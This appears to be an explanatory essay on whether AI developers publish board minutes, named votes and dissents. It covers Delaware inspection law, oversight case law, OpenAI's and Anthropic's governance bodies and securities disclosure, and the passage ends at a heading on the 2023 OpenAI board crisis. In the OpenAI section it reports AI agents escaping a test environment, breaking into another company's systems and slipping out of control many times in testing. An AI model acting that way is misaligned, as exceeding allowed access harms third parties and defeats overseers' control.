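# Publishing the governance records of AI organisations: board minutes, named votes, dissent and what openness achieves

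## What boards write down and who may read it

A governance record is any written evidence of how a governing body reached a decision, such as a meeting agenda, the papers members received, the minutes, the votes, and objections from outvoted members. Nearly every organisation with a board keeps these records because somebody may later have to prove what the board decided. Far fewer publish them. City councils, central banks and some nonprofit foundations do so routinely. The companies that build the most capable AI systems mostly do not, although several say they govern themselves for the public's benefit.

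People outside AI have long debated whether organisations should publish their governance records. Board members who know that strangers will read their words may prepare better and reason more carefully, but they may also keep their doubts to themselves. The evidence comes from central banks, legislatures, laboratory experiments and company boards. To make sense of it, readers need to know what a board's records contain and who can already see them.

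### The parts of a record

*Minutes* are the approved summary of a meeting. A secretary drafts them, and the members correct the draft and vote at a later meeting to accept it as the official account. A *transcript* records the meeting word for word, so a two-hour argument may fill fifty pages of transcript but only one line of the minutes.

The *resolution* is the text of the decision that members vote on. A *tally* gives only the numbers for and against, while a *named vote* shows how each member voted. *Recorded dissent* is a member's vote against a decision, or objection to it, entered in the record with or without reasons. Directors sometimes have a selfish motive for recording dissent. Under section 174 of Delaware's corporation law, a director who opposed an unlawful dividend can escape personal liability by having the dissent entered in the minute book.

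A *closed session* is a part of a meeting whose discussion the body keeps out of its published record. An *audit trail* is a dated sequence of records that lets an outsider check who decided what, when and on what information. Full minutes alone are not enough, because they may not show when the secretary wrote them or whether the members had seen the test results before they voted.

Ordinary company minutes are sparse. Under the drafting notes to *Minutes of a Meeting of the Board of Directors*, an annotated template for private companies, the secretary records who presented an item, what materials the directors had, what they did, and any abstentions or conflicts of interest, but leaves out directors' personal opinions. The template's standard wording is "Questions were asked and discussion ensued" for debate and "unanimously adopted" for votes, so the secretary has to change it when the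 board is divided.

### One vote at five levels of publication

Suppose an AI developer has a safety committee of five: Ames, who chairs it, Brandt, Costa, Dutta and Eng. They vote 3–2 to release a new model. Ames, Brandt and Costa vote in favour, though Costa does so on the condition that the company restricts the model's most dangerous functions for the first ninety days. Dutta votes against because the testers spent four days testing whether the model can break into computer networks, and she wanted a month. Eng votes against because he received the test results the evening before and had not finished reading them.

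The developer can publish more or less of this.

| Level | What the developer publishes | What an outsider learns |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | "The committee approved the release." | The committee considered the release and agreed to it |
| Tally | Approved, 3–2 | One change of mind would have stopped the release |
| Named votes | For: Ames, Brandt, Costa. Against: Dutta, Eng | Who carries responsibility, and how each member's votes run over time |
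| Reasons | A short statement from each side | Dutta doubts the testing, Eng doubts the procedure, and Costa's vote depends on a promise that anyone can check after ninety days |
| Transcript | Every word of the meeting | How the members got there, including who changed sides and after which remark |

Each of the lower levels reveals a different amount about how members voted. Five members can vote yes or no in 32 ways, 16 of which produce a majority for release. A reader who knows only that the committee approved release cannot tell whether the vote was unanimous or close. A 3–2 tally narrows the 16 possibilities to ten, and named votes narrow them to one. A tally protects individuals unevenly. A 4–1 result leaves five possible dissenters, though colleagues will usually guess the right one, and a 5–0 result reveals how everyone voted.

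Named votes without reasons also have a weakness, because they don't show how Dutta's objection differs from Eng's. A regulator who understood Dutta's objection would ask for more testing, while one who understood Eng's would ask for earlier paperwork and might not object to the model.

The top level, the transcript, adds things that no member would put in a statement. Suppose Costa arrived opposed to the release but changed position after the chief executive mentioned that a rival would launch the following week. Only the transcript would include that. It would also include half-formed questions, mistakes and perhaps a usable description of the model's weak points, and the members would have spoken throughout knowing they were being recorded.

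Appeal courts work at the fourth level. On 25 March 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court split 3–2 over a stockholder's demand to inspect the files of the media company Paramount. Rosenello and Brown of the law firm Skadden observe that such a split is rare in disputes over access to company records. Justice Gary Traynor wrote the majority's opinion, which, according to A&O Shearman's *Del. Supreme Court Expands Section 220 Evidence Rules* (2026), allowed the stockholder to use reliable hearsay and, in exceptional circumstances, evidence that came to light after the demand. Anyone can read the vote count, the author's name and the argument, but the five judges' discussions with each other remain private.

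The levels are not strictly cumulative, since a body can publish reasons without names ("two members thought the testing too brief"). It can also publish any of this the next morning or five years later. A record published after five years is still useful to a historian, but it is too late for a customer deciding now whether to use the model.

### The bodies that govern AI developers

Four kinds of body matter in AI governance. A *nonprofit board* governs an organisation that has no owners, and its directors owe their duty to the organisation's charitable purpose. The OpenAI Foundation, which controls OpenAI's business, has such a board. A *public benefit corporation* is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns with a stated public purpose. Anthropic is one, and so is the OpenAI company beneath the Foundation. A *trust* can hold power over a company without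 running it. The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, for example, can elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors. A *board safety committee* is a small group of directors to which the full board delegates safety questions. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety and security decisions, is part of the Foundation's board. Google and Meta develop AI inside ordinary listed companies, whose shareholders elect the board.

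### Who may read the minutes

By default, almost nobody outside an organisation may read its board minutes. No general American law requires a private company or a nonprofit to publish them, though securities law and recent AI statutes require some disclosure about boards and risks. Even a Delaware public benefit corporation, which must report to its stockholders on its public purpose at least every two years, doesn't have to share that report with anyone else.

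A large share of big American companies, including the for-profit arms of OpenAI and Anthropic, are formed under Delaware law. Section 220 of the Delaware Code gives stockholders a right to inspect company records, which they exercise by sending the company a written demand under oath. The demand must have a "proper purpose", meaning one reasonably related to the person's interest as a stockholder, and must describe both the purpose and the records with reasonable particularity. The records must relate specifically to that purpose. If the company refuses or doesn't reply within five business days, the stockholder can ask the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, to compel inspection. Directors have a separate right that is easier to use. They may examine the company's records for any purpose reasonably related to their role as directors, and a company that objects must prove the purpose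 improper.

Courts accept purposes such as valuing one's shares or investigating possible mismanagement. Public concern about a model's safety would probably not be enough on its own, so an investor would have to present it as a concern about the directors' conduct or the value of the stock.

Delaware narrowed stockholders' inspection rights in 2025. Inspection had once covered formal documents such as minutes, but courts had steadily widened it to include emails, according to Cooley's *Delaware Amends Section 220* (2025). The governor signed the amendment narrowing it on 25 March 2025. According to Goodwin's *What Are Books and Records* (2025), the amendment covers demands and lawsuits made after 17 February of that year. The law now defines "books and records" as only nine kinds of material. These include minutes of the board and its committees, however old, and materials that directors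 received in connection with an action they took. On a plain reading, slides from a safety briefing that led to no action may be excluded.

Stockholders can seek further records in two ways. If a company has no minutes, the court may order it to produce their "functional equivalent", but only to the extent necessary and essential to the stockholder's purpose. The test for any other record, such as an email between two directors, is stricter. The stockholder must show a "compelling need" and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the specific record is necessary and essential, which is a higher standard than the ordinary civil test of more likely than not.

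A&O Shearman's *Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Interpreting Amended Section 220* identifies Magistrate Wright's 2025 decision in *Moran v. Unation, Inc.* as the first ruling on the new text. Robert Moran, the largest outside stockholder of an events platform and its chief executive until April 2025, complained that the chairman had withheld information about the company's finances from him. He demanded twelve categories of records. The chairman rejected the demand in writing, but no lawyer appeared in court for the company, so Wright took Moran's well-pleaded facts as true and awarded him nearly everything. The ruling also defined the "functional equivalent" of a missing record. Reed Smith's *Delaware Court of Chancery Interprets Senate Bill 21's Amended Books and Records* reports the definition as a document that conveys substantially the same information and would lead a reasonable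 reader to substantially the same conclusions. Because only one side argued, the case is a poor guide to how much the new tests will limit stockholders' access to records.

Later requests for additional documents had mixed results. Delaware Corporate & Commercial Litigation Blog's *Chancery Interprets New Section 220* (2026) describes a magistrate's report, after a trial, that specified additional documents for a stockholder who wanted to value shares. In August 2026, stockholders failed to get such documents in a case against the software company Dayforce, which Renck (2026) summarises in *Another “Minute About Minutes”*. They wanted to know how the board had come to agree to a merger. The magistrate found several places where the minutes differed from the account of the negotiations that the company had sent to its stockholders, and noted closed executive sessions that appeared to have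 no minutes of their own. These findings gave the stockholders a credible basis to investigate. Renck writes that under older precedent they might also have given the stockholders access to the directors' informal materials, but the magistrate held that the stockholders had not met the amended law's standard of proof for obtaining them.

Together, the amendment to Section 220 and the Dayforce decision have an odd effect on a board's incentives. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Recent Updates on Section 220 Demands* (2025) presents the amendment as a benefit for companies that keep thorough and consistent records, but Dayforce suggests that companies with patchy records may get much of the same benefit. Under the statute, a board with no minutes may have to produce equivalent records, whereas a board with thin minutes is protected by the heavier burden of proof on anyone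 seeking more. Dayforce does not settle the point, because it is one magistrate's decision and a judge of the same court can revise it.

An investor who used section 220 against the imaginary developer could expect to get the committee's minutes and the test reports its members had in front of them, if the committee belonged to the company's own board. The email that Dutta sent to Eng the night before would almost certainly stay with the company. The company could also black out passages unrelated to the investor's purpose and impose confidentiality conditions. Even after an inspection, the public usually sees such minutes only if the investor sues and quotes them in the complaint. The company may insist that the complaint incorporate everything it handed over, so that the judge can read the quotations in context.

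Section 220 also covers only the company and the subsidiaries it controls, not the bodies above or outside it. This makes the bodies with the strongest public mission the hardest for an investor to inspect. A stockholder in OpenAI's for-profit arm could demand that company's minutes, but the Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit above it. The trustees who choose Anthropic's directors are also outside the company.

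Nonprofit corporations have no stockholders. Some have voting members with a similar right to inspect records, but many have none and let the board choose its own successors. Such a board answers mainly to the state's attorney general, who can demand documents and go to court if the directors misuse charitable assets or abandon the charitable purpose. The attorneys general of Delaware and California used that authority to negotiate terms with OpenAI when it restructured in 2025. But an attorney general has many charities to oversee and no general duty to publish the documents the office obtains. Ordinary donors, users and journalists can read the minutes of a nonprofit without members only if the board chooses to release them.

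### Why lawyers advise short minutes

The main worry is discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit at which each side must hand over relevant documents. Section 220 does not limit discovery, so a stockholder already in litigation has the same access as any other litigant. Criminals might, for example, use the developer's new model to shut down a hospital's computers six months after the vote. If the hospital sued, minutes in which Dutta calls four days of network testing inadequate would be its best evidence, because they would show that the committee had heard of the danger and gone ahead. Minutes that recorded only "discussion ensued" would be much less useful to the hospital.

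Legal privilege is a second reason. Communications between a client and its lawyer are normally protected from discovery, but a company can lose that protection by disclosing them. If Eng asks the company's lawyer whether a rushed release would break the law, and the secretary writes down the answer, anyone who later receives the minutes may argue that the company has waived its privilege. The drafting notes to *Minutes of a Meeting of the Board of Directors* address this by having the secretary record the subject of legal advice but not its substance.

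The same notes also rule out recordings and AI note-takers unless the board has adopted a clear policy on them. They recommend destroying drafts and directors' personal notes, in line with the company's document retention policy. The approved minutes are then the only account, so outsiders can't see what the secretary changed. If the board has looked at a sensitive document, the notes suggest describing it as "previously distributed to the directors" instead of attaching it. In Delaware, this now offers less protection than it seems to, because the amended section 220 covers materials given to directors in connection with an action even if they weren't attached to the minutes.

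This advice is sensible for a client who wants to lose fewer lawsuits, but it depends on the assumption that plaintiffs gain more from what a board wrote down than from what it left out. That assumption has proved badly wrong in Delaware's cases on safety oversight.

### When silence counted against directors

Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas company that makes little besides ice cream, recalled all of its products in April 2015 after an outbreak of listeria bacteria that killed three people. A stockholder sued the directors for failing in their duty of oversight, which Delaware courts trace to a 1996 decision called *Caremark*. Directors breach this duty only if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system for informing them about central risks, or if they set one up and then consciously ignore it. Such claims rarely succeed, and the Court of Chancery dismissed this one.

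The Delaware Supreme Court reversed that dismissal in *Marchand v. Barnhill*. Chief Justice Strine (2019) based the reasoning on minutes that the stockholder had obtained through a demand for books and records. Management knew of five positive listeria tests in 2013 and ten in 2014. The minutes of the January, February and March 2014 board meetings contained no report of them. The April minutes recorded a brief discussion of operations at two plants and news of a good report from a state environmental agency. The only mention of sanitation that year was one line in the September minutes, which recorded that an outside audit had gone well. The company had further positive tests by the time the board met on 19 February 2015, but the subject did not come up. The first recall followed four days later.

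At that stage of a case a court must draw fair inferences in the plaintiff's favour, so it inferred from month after month of silence that nobody had told the board anything. The directors replied that regulators inspected the plants and that managers regularly briefed them on "operational issues". Strine was unpersuaded, because managers discuss some operational issue at every board meeting of every company. He contrasted the case with *Stone v. Ritter*, in which a bank had paid $50 million in fines but its directors still won because they could show that the bank had a compliance programme and that the board received regular reports. The 2019 decision let the claim proceed to discovery but did not find any director liable.

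In the same case, the courts disagreed about what a recorded vote showed. W.J. Rankin, a director who owed his career to the family that ran Blue Bell, had once voted differently from the chief executive on whether one person should hold both that job and the chairmanship. The lower court took this as a sign that Rankin could judge the chief executive impartially. Strine gave it little weight because differing from a friend over governance is easier than deciding to sue him. Outsiders who use named votes to measure independence face the same difficulty, since a member who dissents freely on small matters may never do so on the most important one.

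The Court of Chancery applied the approach to Boeing in September 2021, after two fatal crashes of the 737 MAX, and refused to dismiss a claim that directors had neglected airplane safety. Stockholders had used company records to allege that no board committee was responsible for airplane safety and that the full board did not regularly discuss it. The case settled for $237.5 million, according to JD Supra's *Boeing's Board Agrees to $237.5 Million*. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Weil Gotshal Discusses Boeing Decision and Board Oversight of Product Safety Risks* (2021), the law firm Weil Gotshal advised that directors should oversee the risks of the products their company depends on, and should document that work in a form the company can produce when a stockholder demands it.

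Good records can also help directors whose memories conflict. Renck reports that, on the same August day as the Dayforce ruling, Delaware's Chancellor had to decide whether a board had discussed a topic after its members gave inconsistent testimony. The Chancellor concluded that it probably had, because the topic was on the agenda and had its own slide, and the meeting had lasted two days.

These cases are a strong argument for recording safety discussions in the minutes, but a much weaker one for the upper levels of publication. Blue Bell's directors got into trouble because safety was absent from their minutes. A few routine lines each quarter about listeria reports, the questions directors asked and the steps they ordered would have changed the case. No court asked for a record of each director's opinion, let alone for the minutes to be published online. A company can completely satisfy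 the oversight cases with a private file that lists the test reports, the length of the discussion and the result.

The case for including Dutta's objection in that file is stronger than the advice on short minutes suggests. If the company leaves it out, she can still testify about it, and she may have put it in an email, which discovery can reach even where section 220 cannot. The hospital's lawyers would then have her warning, but the company would have no record made at the time of why three of her colleagues thought the testing was sufficient.

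## What AI developers disclose about their boards

For years after its founding in 2015, OpenAI said it would give copies of its governing documents, conflict-of-interest policy and financial statements to anyone who asked. It said so on Form 990, the public tax return that American charities file each year. WIRED asked for the documents in late 2023, weeks after the board had dismissed and reinstated the chief executive. OpenAI sent only a narrow financial statement, WIRED reported in January 2024. It said that it had stopped distributing other internal documents in 2022 and that this was normal for the industry.

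The withdrawn offer was narrower than it sounds, because a charity's governing documents are its certificate of incorporation and its bylaws, which set out who can vote on what but not how anyone voted. On Form 990, a charity ticks yes or no to show whether it made written records, at the time, of meetings of its board and of any committee that can act for the board. The public can therefore learn that minutes exist but gains no right to read them.

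The conflict-of-interest policy was probably the bigger loss. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by staff of the advocacy groups Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI, complained in September 2026 that OpenAI had still not disclosed the policy's details. Two months earlier, OpenAI had appointed two directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, whose companies are large enough customers that OpenAI profiles them on its website. Without the details, outsiders cannot tell how the policy is supposed to handle this possible conflict.

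### What OpenAI must show to officials

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by its nonprofit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object after OpenAI accepted a list of commitments. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets these out in detail in 28 numbered clauses, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) summarises a closely matching set. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of a nonprofit, and her office took OpenAI's beneficiaries to be all of humanity.

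Several of California's clauses oblige OpenAI to create a record or hand over information. Most of them do so for the attorney general alone.

| Clause | What OpenAI must produce | Attorney general's access | Public access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | The OpenAI Charter, a statement of the company's principles | Yes | Yes |
| 7 | The nonprofit's written approval before the company takes any of six steps, such as rewriting its mission or selling material assets | No automatic copy | No duty to publish |
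| 9 | The contract that gives the Safety and Security Committee an approval right over the company's safety and security actions | A copy, and any material amendments | No duty to publish |
| 11 | Notice of material changes to the committee's authority | In advance | No duty to publish |
| 17 | A report on progress toward the mission, at least once a year | Yes | Yes |
| 18 | Meetings with nonprofit directors twice a year and with senior company staff every quarter, plus timely information | Yes | No duty to publish |
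| 19–20 | Written notice before the nonprofit consents to a change of control, a new mission, weaker nonprofit rights or a move out of California | At least 21 days ahead, with all material facts | No duty to publish |

The attorney general's rights have some force. If OpenAI's notice under clause 19 leaves out required information, it does not count as filed and the 21-day period does not start. The attorney general can also hire experts to review the transaction at the nonprofit's expense.

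However, most of these rights concern changes to the organisation's structure, not decisions to release a model. No clause requires OpenAI to give anyone its minutes, its directors' votes or their objections. If the imaginary committee in the previous section belonged to OpenAI and approved a release 3–2, it would not have to notify the attorney general. He might hear of Dutta's objection if he asked the right question at one of the regular meetings. He could also use his ordinary powers to investigate charities, which do not depend on the memorandum.

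Clause 8 is the hardest to check from outside because it governs directors' reasons. On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only the mission and must ignore stockholders' financial interests. Neither a vote tally nor a list of who voted which way can show whether they complied, because a director might approve a risky release out of confidence in the tests or out of concern for revenue. Testing compliance would require the directors' reasons or a transcript, which are the two fullest levels of publication. The attorneys general negotiated this demanding standard but did not require a record of the directors' reasoning.

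The arrangement may also change. Fortune (2026) quotes a critic who would not be surprised if OpenAI went back to the attorneys general for modifications because the structure made it hard to sell shares at a good price. The memorandum does not require either side to announce such a request.

### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 and gave it ninety days to review the company's safeguards. In September, OpenAI published a summary of the committee's recommendations, which included independent oversight of safety, stronger security and more openness about safety work. OpenAI also said that company leaders would brief the committee on safety evaluations before major releases, and that the committee could delay a release. This disclosure covered decisions, reporting what the committee recommended and what the board accepted,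 but not whether any member had wanted something stronger.

The committee's formal authority comes from a board resolution dated 15 September 2024, which the memorandum identifies as a "Unanimous Written Consent". Delaware law lets directors act without a meeting only if all of them consent, so anyone who knows who sat on the board that day can tell from the title how each director voted. The memorandum quotes one line of the resolution, on overseeing "safety and security processes and practices", and Not For Private Gain calls for OpenAI to release the rest.

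The most informative disclosure about the committee's work came in May 2026, when its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He said the committee had formally requested a delay to a model twice, and that its requests for more data had delayed models on many other occasions. He also said nobody had pushed back. His testimony is evidence that the committee does more than approve what management brings it. But the public still doesn't know which models the committee delayed, for how long, or whether its members agreed.

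Not For Private Gain graded OpenAI on twenty of the restructuring commitments. It marked five as compliant and eight as "presumed compliant", usually because nobody had reported a breach. Three were potentially noncompliant, one was partially compliant, one was uncertain, and two were not yet due. The campaigners opposed the restructuring, so their labels deserve some caution. The large "presumed" group is still informative, because people who had followed the company closely for a year could not confirm that the contract behind the committee's approval right remained in place. They marked the committee's power to halt releases as compliant only because Kolter had testified about it.

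In early September 2026, OpenAI had not yet published its first report on progress toward the mission or named a second director to sit only on the nonprofit's board. Both public milestones were due around late October. Kolter was then the only nonprofit director who did not also sit on the company's board, so the nonprofit's other directors were supervising a board they belonged to.

The gap in the record became more serious after July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 27 June, staff had linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that it did not need to be stopped. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and three days later OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the Safety and Security Committee about the earlier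 failures. OpenAI announced that the committee would oversee the investigation that followed.

This is the same problem as at Blue Bell, except that outsiders don't know whether the committee's minutes record any reports of incidents. A dated list of the incidents reported to the committee would settle this, and OpenAI could publish it without revealing how any member voted. The campaigners ask for something close to this in the mission report, along with an account of when the committee required safeguards or delayed a model.

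On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued both OpenAI and the OpenAI Foundation. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew of. According to Bonta, the company answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. In his opening allegations, he blames a culture that put growth ahead of safety, but he does not mention the board or its safety committee.

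OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published, and said Bonta was singling out OpenAI for a problem every major laboratory had identified.

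No court has yet tested Bonta's allegations. If they are true, they weaken the argument that confidential access for officials can replace publication. Bonta had a signed promise of timely information and the power to issue subpoenas, yet a year later he told a judge that he could not get the facts. If the suit reaches discovery, his lawyers can ask for the committee's minutes, and some could become public as exhibits.

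### Anthropic's trust and its founders

The body at Anthropic with the clearest public mission is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses most of the directors. Anthropic says it created the trust because the law allows a public benefit corporation's directors to weigh the public interest but does not make them answer to the public. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by lawyers who had worked on the trust, describes its design. The trustees serve one-year terms, and a large enough majority of stockholders can change the arrangement without the trustees' consent.

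Outsiders had to search for how large a majority was needed to change Anthropic's trust. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* describes how its author obtained the certificate from the State of Delaware, which keeps such documents for every company formed there. The certificate contained the voting thresholds for changing the trust, but the author thought little else in it was new and important. He still had, in some form, his main worry that stockholders might be able to make the trust powerless.

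Anthropic disclosed much more when it decided to sell shares to the public, because a company must first file a registration statement, whose main part is the prospectus for investors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 26 October, sets out how control of the company is divided. The trust's power over the board comes from its Class T stock. The seven co-founders hold a single Class F share through a company called Founder LLC. That share carries 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters, including the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose. Employees other than the founders receive Class E stock, which carries votes only on limited matters.

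Anthropic disclosed in its amended filing of 2 November that the trust elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who read the October filing closely, concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust will run the company only once enough founders have left.

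The prospectus discloses a good deal about who has votes but less about how those people will use them, because both controlling bodies vote as a block. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that a majority of the seven co-founders directs the Class F share. Four founders can therefore cast 50.1% of the votes over the objections of the other three, and the company's official count would be the same as if all seven had agreed.

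The trust's appointments hide disagreement in the same way. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* puts the trust's intended size at five trustees. If they decide by simple majority, 16 combinations of votes would appoint a director, the same number as for the five-member committee that approved a model, and the public would see only the appointment.

Anthropic does announce such appointments. When Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined the board, Anthropic credited the trust and quoted Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, on his record of bringing medicines to patients. Anthropic also publishes statements from departing trustees. In theirs, Kanika Bahl and Zachary Robinson praised the seriousness and commitment of Anthropic's leaders. These announcements report decisions and praise the people involved, but a reader can't tell from them whether the trustees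 considered other candidates or what they want the new director to do. The Federal Reserve committee that sets interest rates, by contrast, publishes how each member voted. Ben Bernanke, whose arrival as a trustee Anthropic announced, used to chair the Federal Reserve.

The board also has a safety and risk committee. *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story in The Standard, names its members at the time of the filing as Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Under Delaware's default rules, a committee of two can act only if both members agree, so if Anthropic announced that the committee had approved a release, readers would know how each member voted without a published record of named votes. They still wouldn't know the reasons, or whether other proposals had failed because the two members disagreed.

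An investor may find it easier to obtain this committee's minutes than those of OpenAI's committee. This committee belongs to the company's own board, so stockholders with a proper purpose can demand its minutes under section 220.

### What a stock-market listing adds

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. From then on, the company had to report certain events publicly within four business days on Form 8-K. Two of the form's items concern boards and votes.

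Item 5.02 requires a company to briefly describe any disagreement over its operations, policies or practices that leads a director to resign or refuse to stand for re-election, if an executive officer knows about the disagreement. The company must also file any letter the director wrote on the subject. The director can then reply, saying whether they agree with the company's description, and the company must file that reply too.

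Suppose Dutta sat on the board of a listed developer. If she voted against the release and stayed, the public would learn nothing from Item 5.02. If she resigned with a letter about four days of network testing, the letter would be public within a week. If she resigned citing other commitments, investors would learn only the date she left. The rule therefore reveals dissent only when a director resigns and is willing to put her reasons on record.

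The rule also applies only to directors of the listed company. By design, Kolter sits on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit but not on the company's. If he resigned in protest after OpenAI listed its shares, Item 5.02 would not require the company to describe his disagreement. The same holds for Anthropic's trustees. If the trust removed one of its directors, Anthropic would have to report the removal, but usually not the trustees' reasons.

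Item 5.07 requires the company to report the number of stockholder votes for and against each proposal and nominee, and the abstentions. This is disclosure at the tally level, but for the owners rather than the directors. At Anthropic, the founders' share carries 50.1% of general votes, so no proposal that needs a simple majority of those votes can pass if the founders oppose it. The result will therefore show how the founders' share voted, and outsiders can subtract it to see whether most public investors disagreed with the founders. For example, if the founders opposed a proposal that received 30% of all votes cast, and every share voted, then about 60% of the remaining votes supported it.

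Listed companies also send stockholders a proxy statement before each annual meeting. It must state how often the board met, name any director who missed more than a quarter of the meetings, identify the directors whom the board regards as independent, and describe the board's role in overseeing risk. These statements routinely include several of the things Not For Private Gain calls for from OpenAI, such as the membership of its board committees. A listing would get the public that information faster than a campaign has, but it would not reveal how any director voted, because no securities form requires that.

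Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company", meaning that a single holder or group has more than half the votes for directors. It exempts such companies from some of the usual independence requirements, including having an independent nominating committee. The Standard reports that Anthropic has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominations and governance committee.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

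Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, Google's listed parent, so the public record is mostly Alphabet's. DeepMind's British company also files its accounts and the names of its directors with the companies registry. British law requires it to keep minutes of its directors' meetings for ten years, but not to file them. Google DeepMind has disclosed two internal bodies that review risky work, an AGI Safety Council and a Responsibility and Safety Council, and has named their leaders. This falls short even of the decision level because it doesn't include what the councils decided.

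Meta files the same forms as Alphabet. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of its votes through special shares, so the tallies are mainly useful for showing what other shareholders think. They can also give an early warning. The Straits Times notes that Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion over children's safety, after years of resisting activist shareholders who had tried to raise the subject at annual meetings. Investors could see how much support those shareholders' proposals received, but not what Meta's directors thought of them.

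xAI, Musk's AI company, shows how little a private developer has to reveal. It began in 2023 as a public benefit corporation in Nevada. CNBC reported in August 2025 that the company had given up that status by May 2024, without announcing it, and that the change had come to light through state records. For more than a year the public could have believed that the company was under a legal duty which its owners had already removed. xAI became part of SpaceX in February 2026, and SpaceX listed its shares that June, so its board now falls under the rules on departures and stockholder votes.

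Set against the five levels, the developers are closer together than their public missions would suggest.

| Who votes | Level the public normally reaches | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Decision, occasionally | Company announcements and Kolter's testimony |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Decision, for appointments | Company announcements |
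| Anthropic's founders, through their shared vote | Decision | The result of each stockholder vote |
| Directors of Anthropic, Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX | Decision, for events that securities rules list | Form 8-K and the proxy statement |
| Stockholders of those four companies | Tally | Form 8-K, Item 5.07 |

OpenAI and Anthropic are not known to have published board minutes or routine named votes. Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX could publish theirs, but the forms they must file do not require it. The fullest public voting record is that of stockholders, who have the least say in deciding whether a model is safe to release.

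### What AI laws and rankings ask for

Recent AI laws require developers to publish how they manage risk, but not the records of their boards. Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, the largest developers must publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks, including the internal governance practices that ensure they follow it. They must also give employees an anonymous way to report dangers, and pass those reports and the company's responses to its officers and directors at least once a quarter. This creates the kind of board paper that was missing at Blue Bell, but the public has no right to see it.

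New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, likewise mainly requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents to the state. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI undertake to assign responsibility for serious risks at every level of the organisation, including oversight by the board or one of its committees. They send their full frameworks to the EU's AI Office and publish summaries where needed to assess or reduce the risks. None of these three measures requires a developer to publish minutes, votes or dissents.

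Legal duties can make it less clear to the public who decides. OpenAI wrote a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to comply with SB 53 and the European code. Its older, voluntary Preparedness Framework makes an internal Safety Advisory Group responsible for judging whether a model has crossed a danger threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient. Not For Private Gain found that the newer document leaves out this assignment. Since OpenAI risks penalties under SB 53 for breaking the newer framework but not the older one, its lawyers had a reason to promise less in it. OpenAI had also not updated the older framework to reflect the restructuring, and that document did not mention that the Safety and Security Committee could stop a release.

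Two rankings score developers on openness and safety, but neither measures board transparency. One of them, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford, counts how many of 100 pieces of information a company discloses about how it builds, tests and distributes its models. The average score fell to about 40 in the December 2025 edition, from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95 and xAI scored 14. IBM could reach its score without publishing any directors' votes, because all 100 items are about models.

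The AI Safety Index, from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, has expert reviewers grade companies in six areas. One is governance and accountability, which includes legal structure and whistleblowing policy. In December 2025 the reviewers gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ overall, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI and Meta a D. A company can earn credit in the governance area for having a trust or a nonprofit above it, even if outsiders cannot see how that body votes.

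## The 2023 dismissal of OpenAI's chief executive and the records that came out later

On 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and gave its reasons in two sentences. Four days later it agreed to take him back. The public learned most of what it now knows about the decision in 2025 and 2026, when the people involved gave evidence under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Their evidence partly makes up for the missing governance record, but most of it relies on memory, and Altman disputes much of it.

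### What the board announced

The directors said that a "deliberative review process" had found Altman "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", that this had made it harder for them to do their job, and that they no longer had confidence in him. OpenAI (2023) published these reasons and announced that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, would become interim chief executive, and that Greg Brockman would no longer chair the board but would remain president.

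On the five-level scale, this was a decision with a general reason. The directors gave no example of what Altman had misstated or left out. They didn't say when the review began, what they had read, or whether Altman had answered their concerns. They also gave no vote count, whereas the Wikimedia Foundation named the trustees who voted for and against when its board removed one of its members in 2015.

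The announcement listed the four remaining directors: OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. With Altman and Brockman gone, only these four could have carried the vote, so readers could tell who was responsible. But the four had published almost nothing that anyone could use to defend them.

### Five days without an explanation

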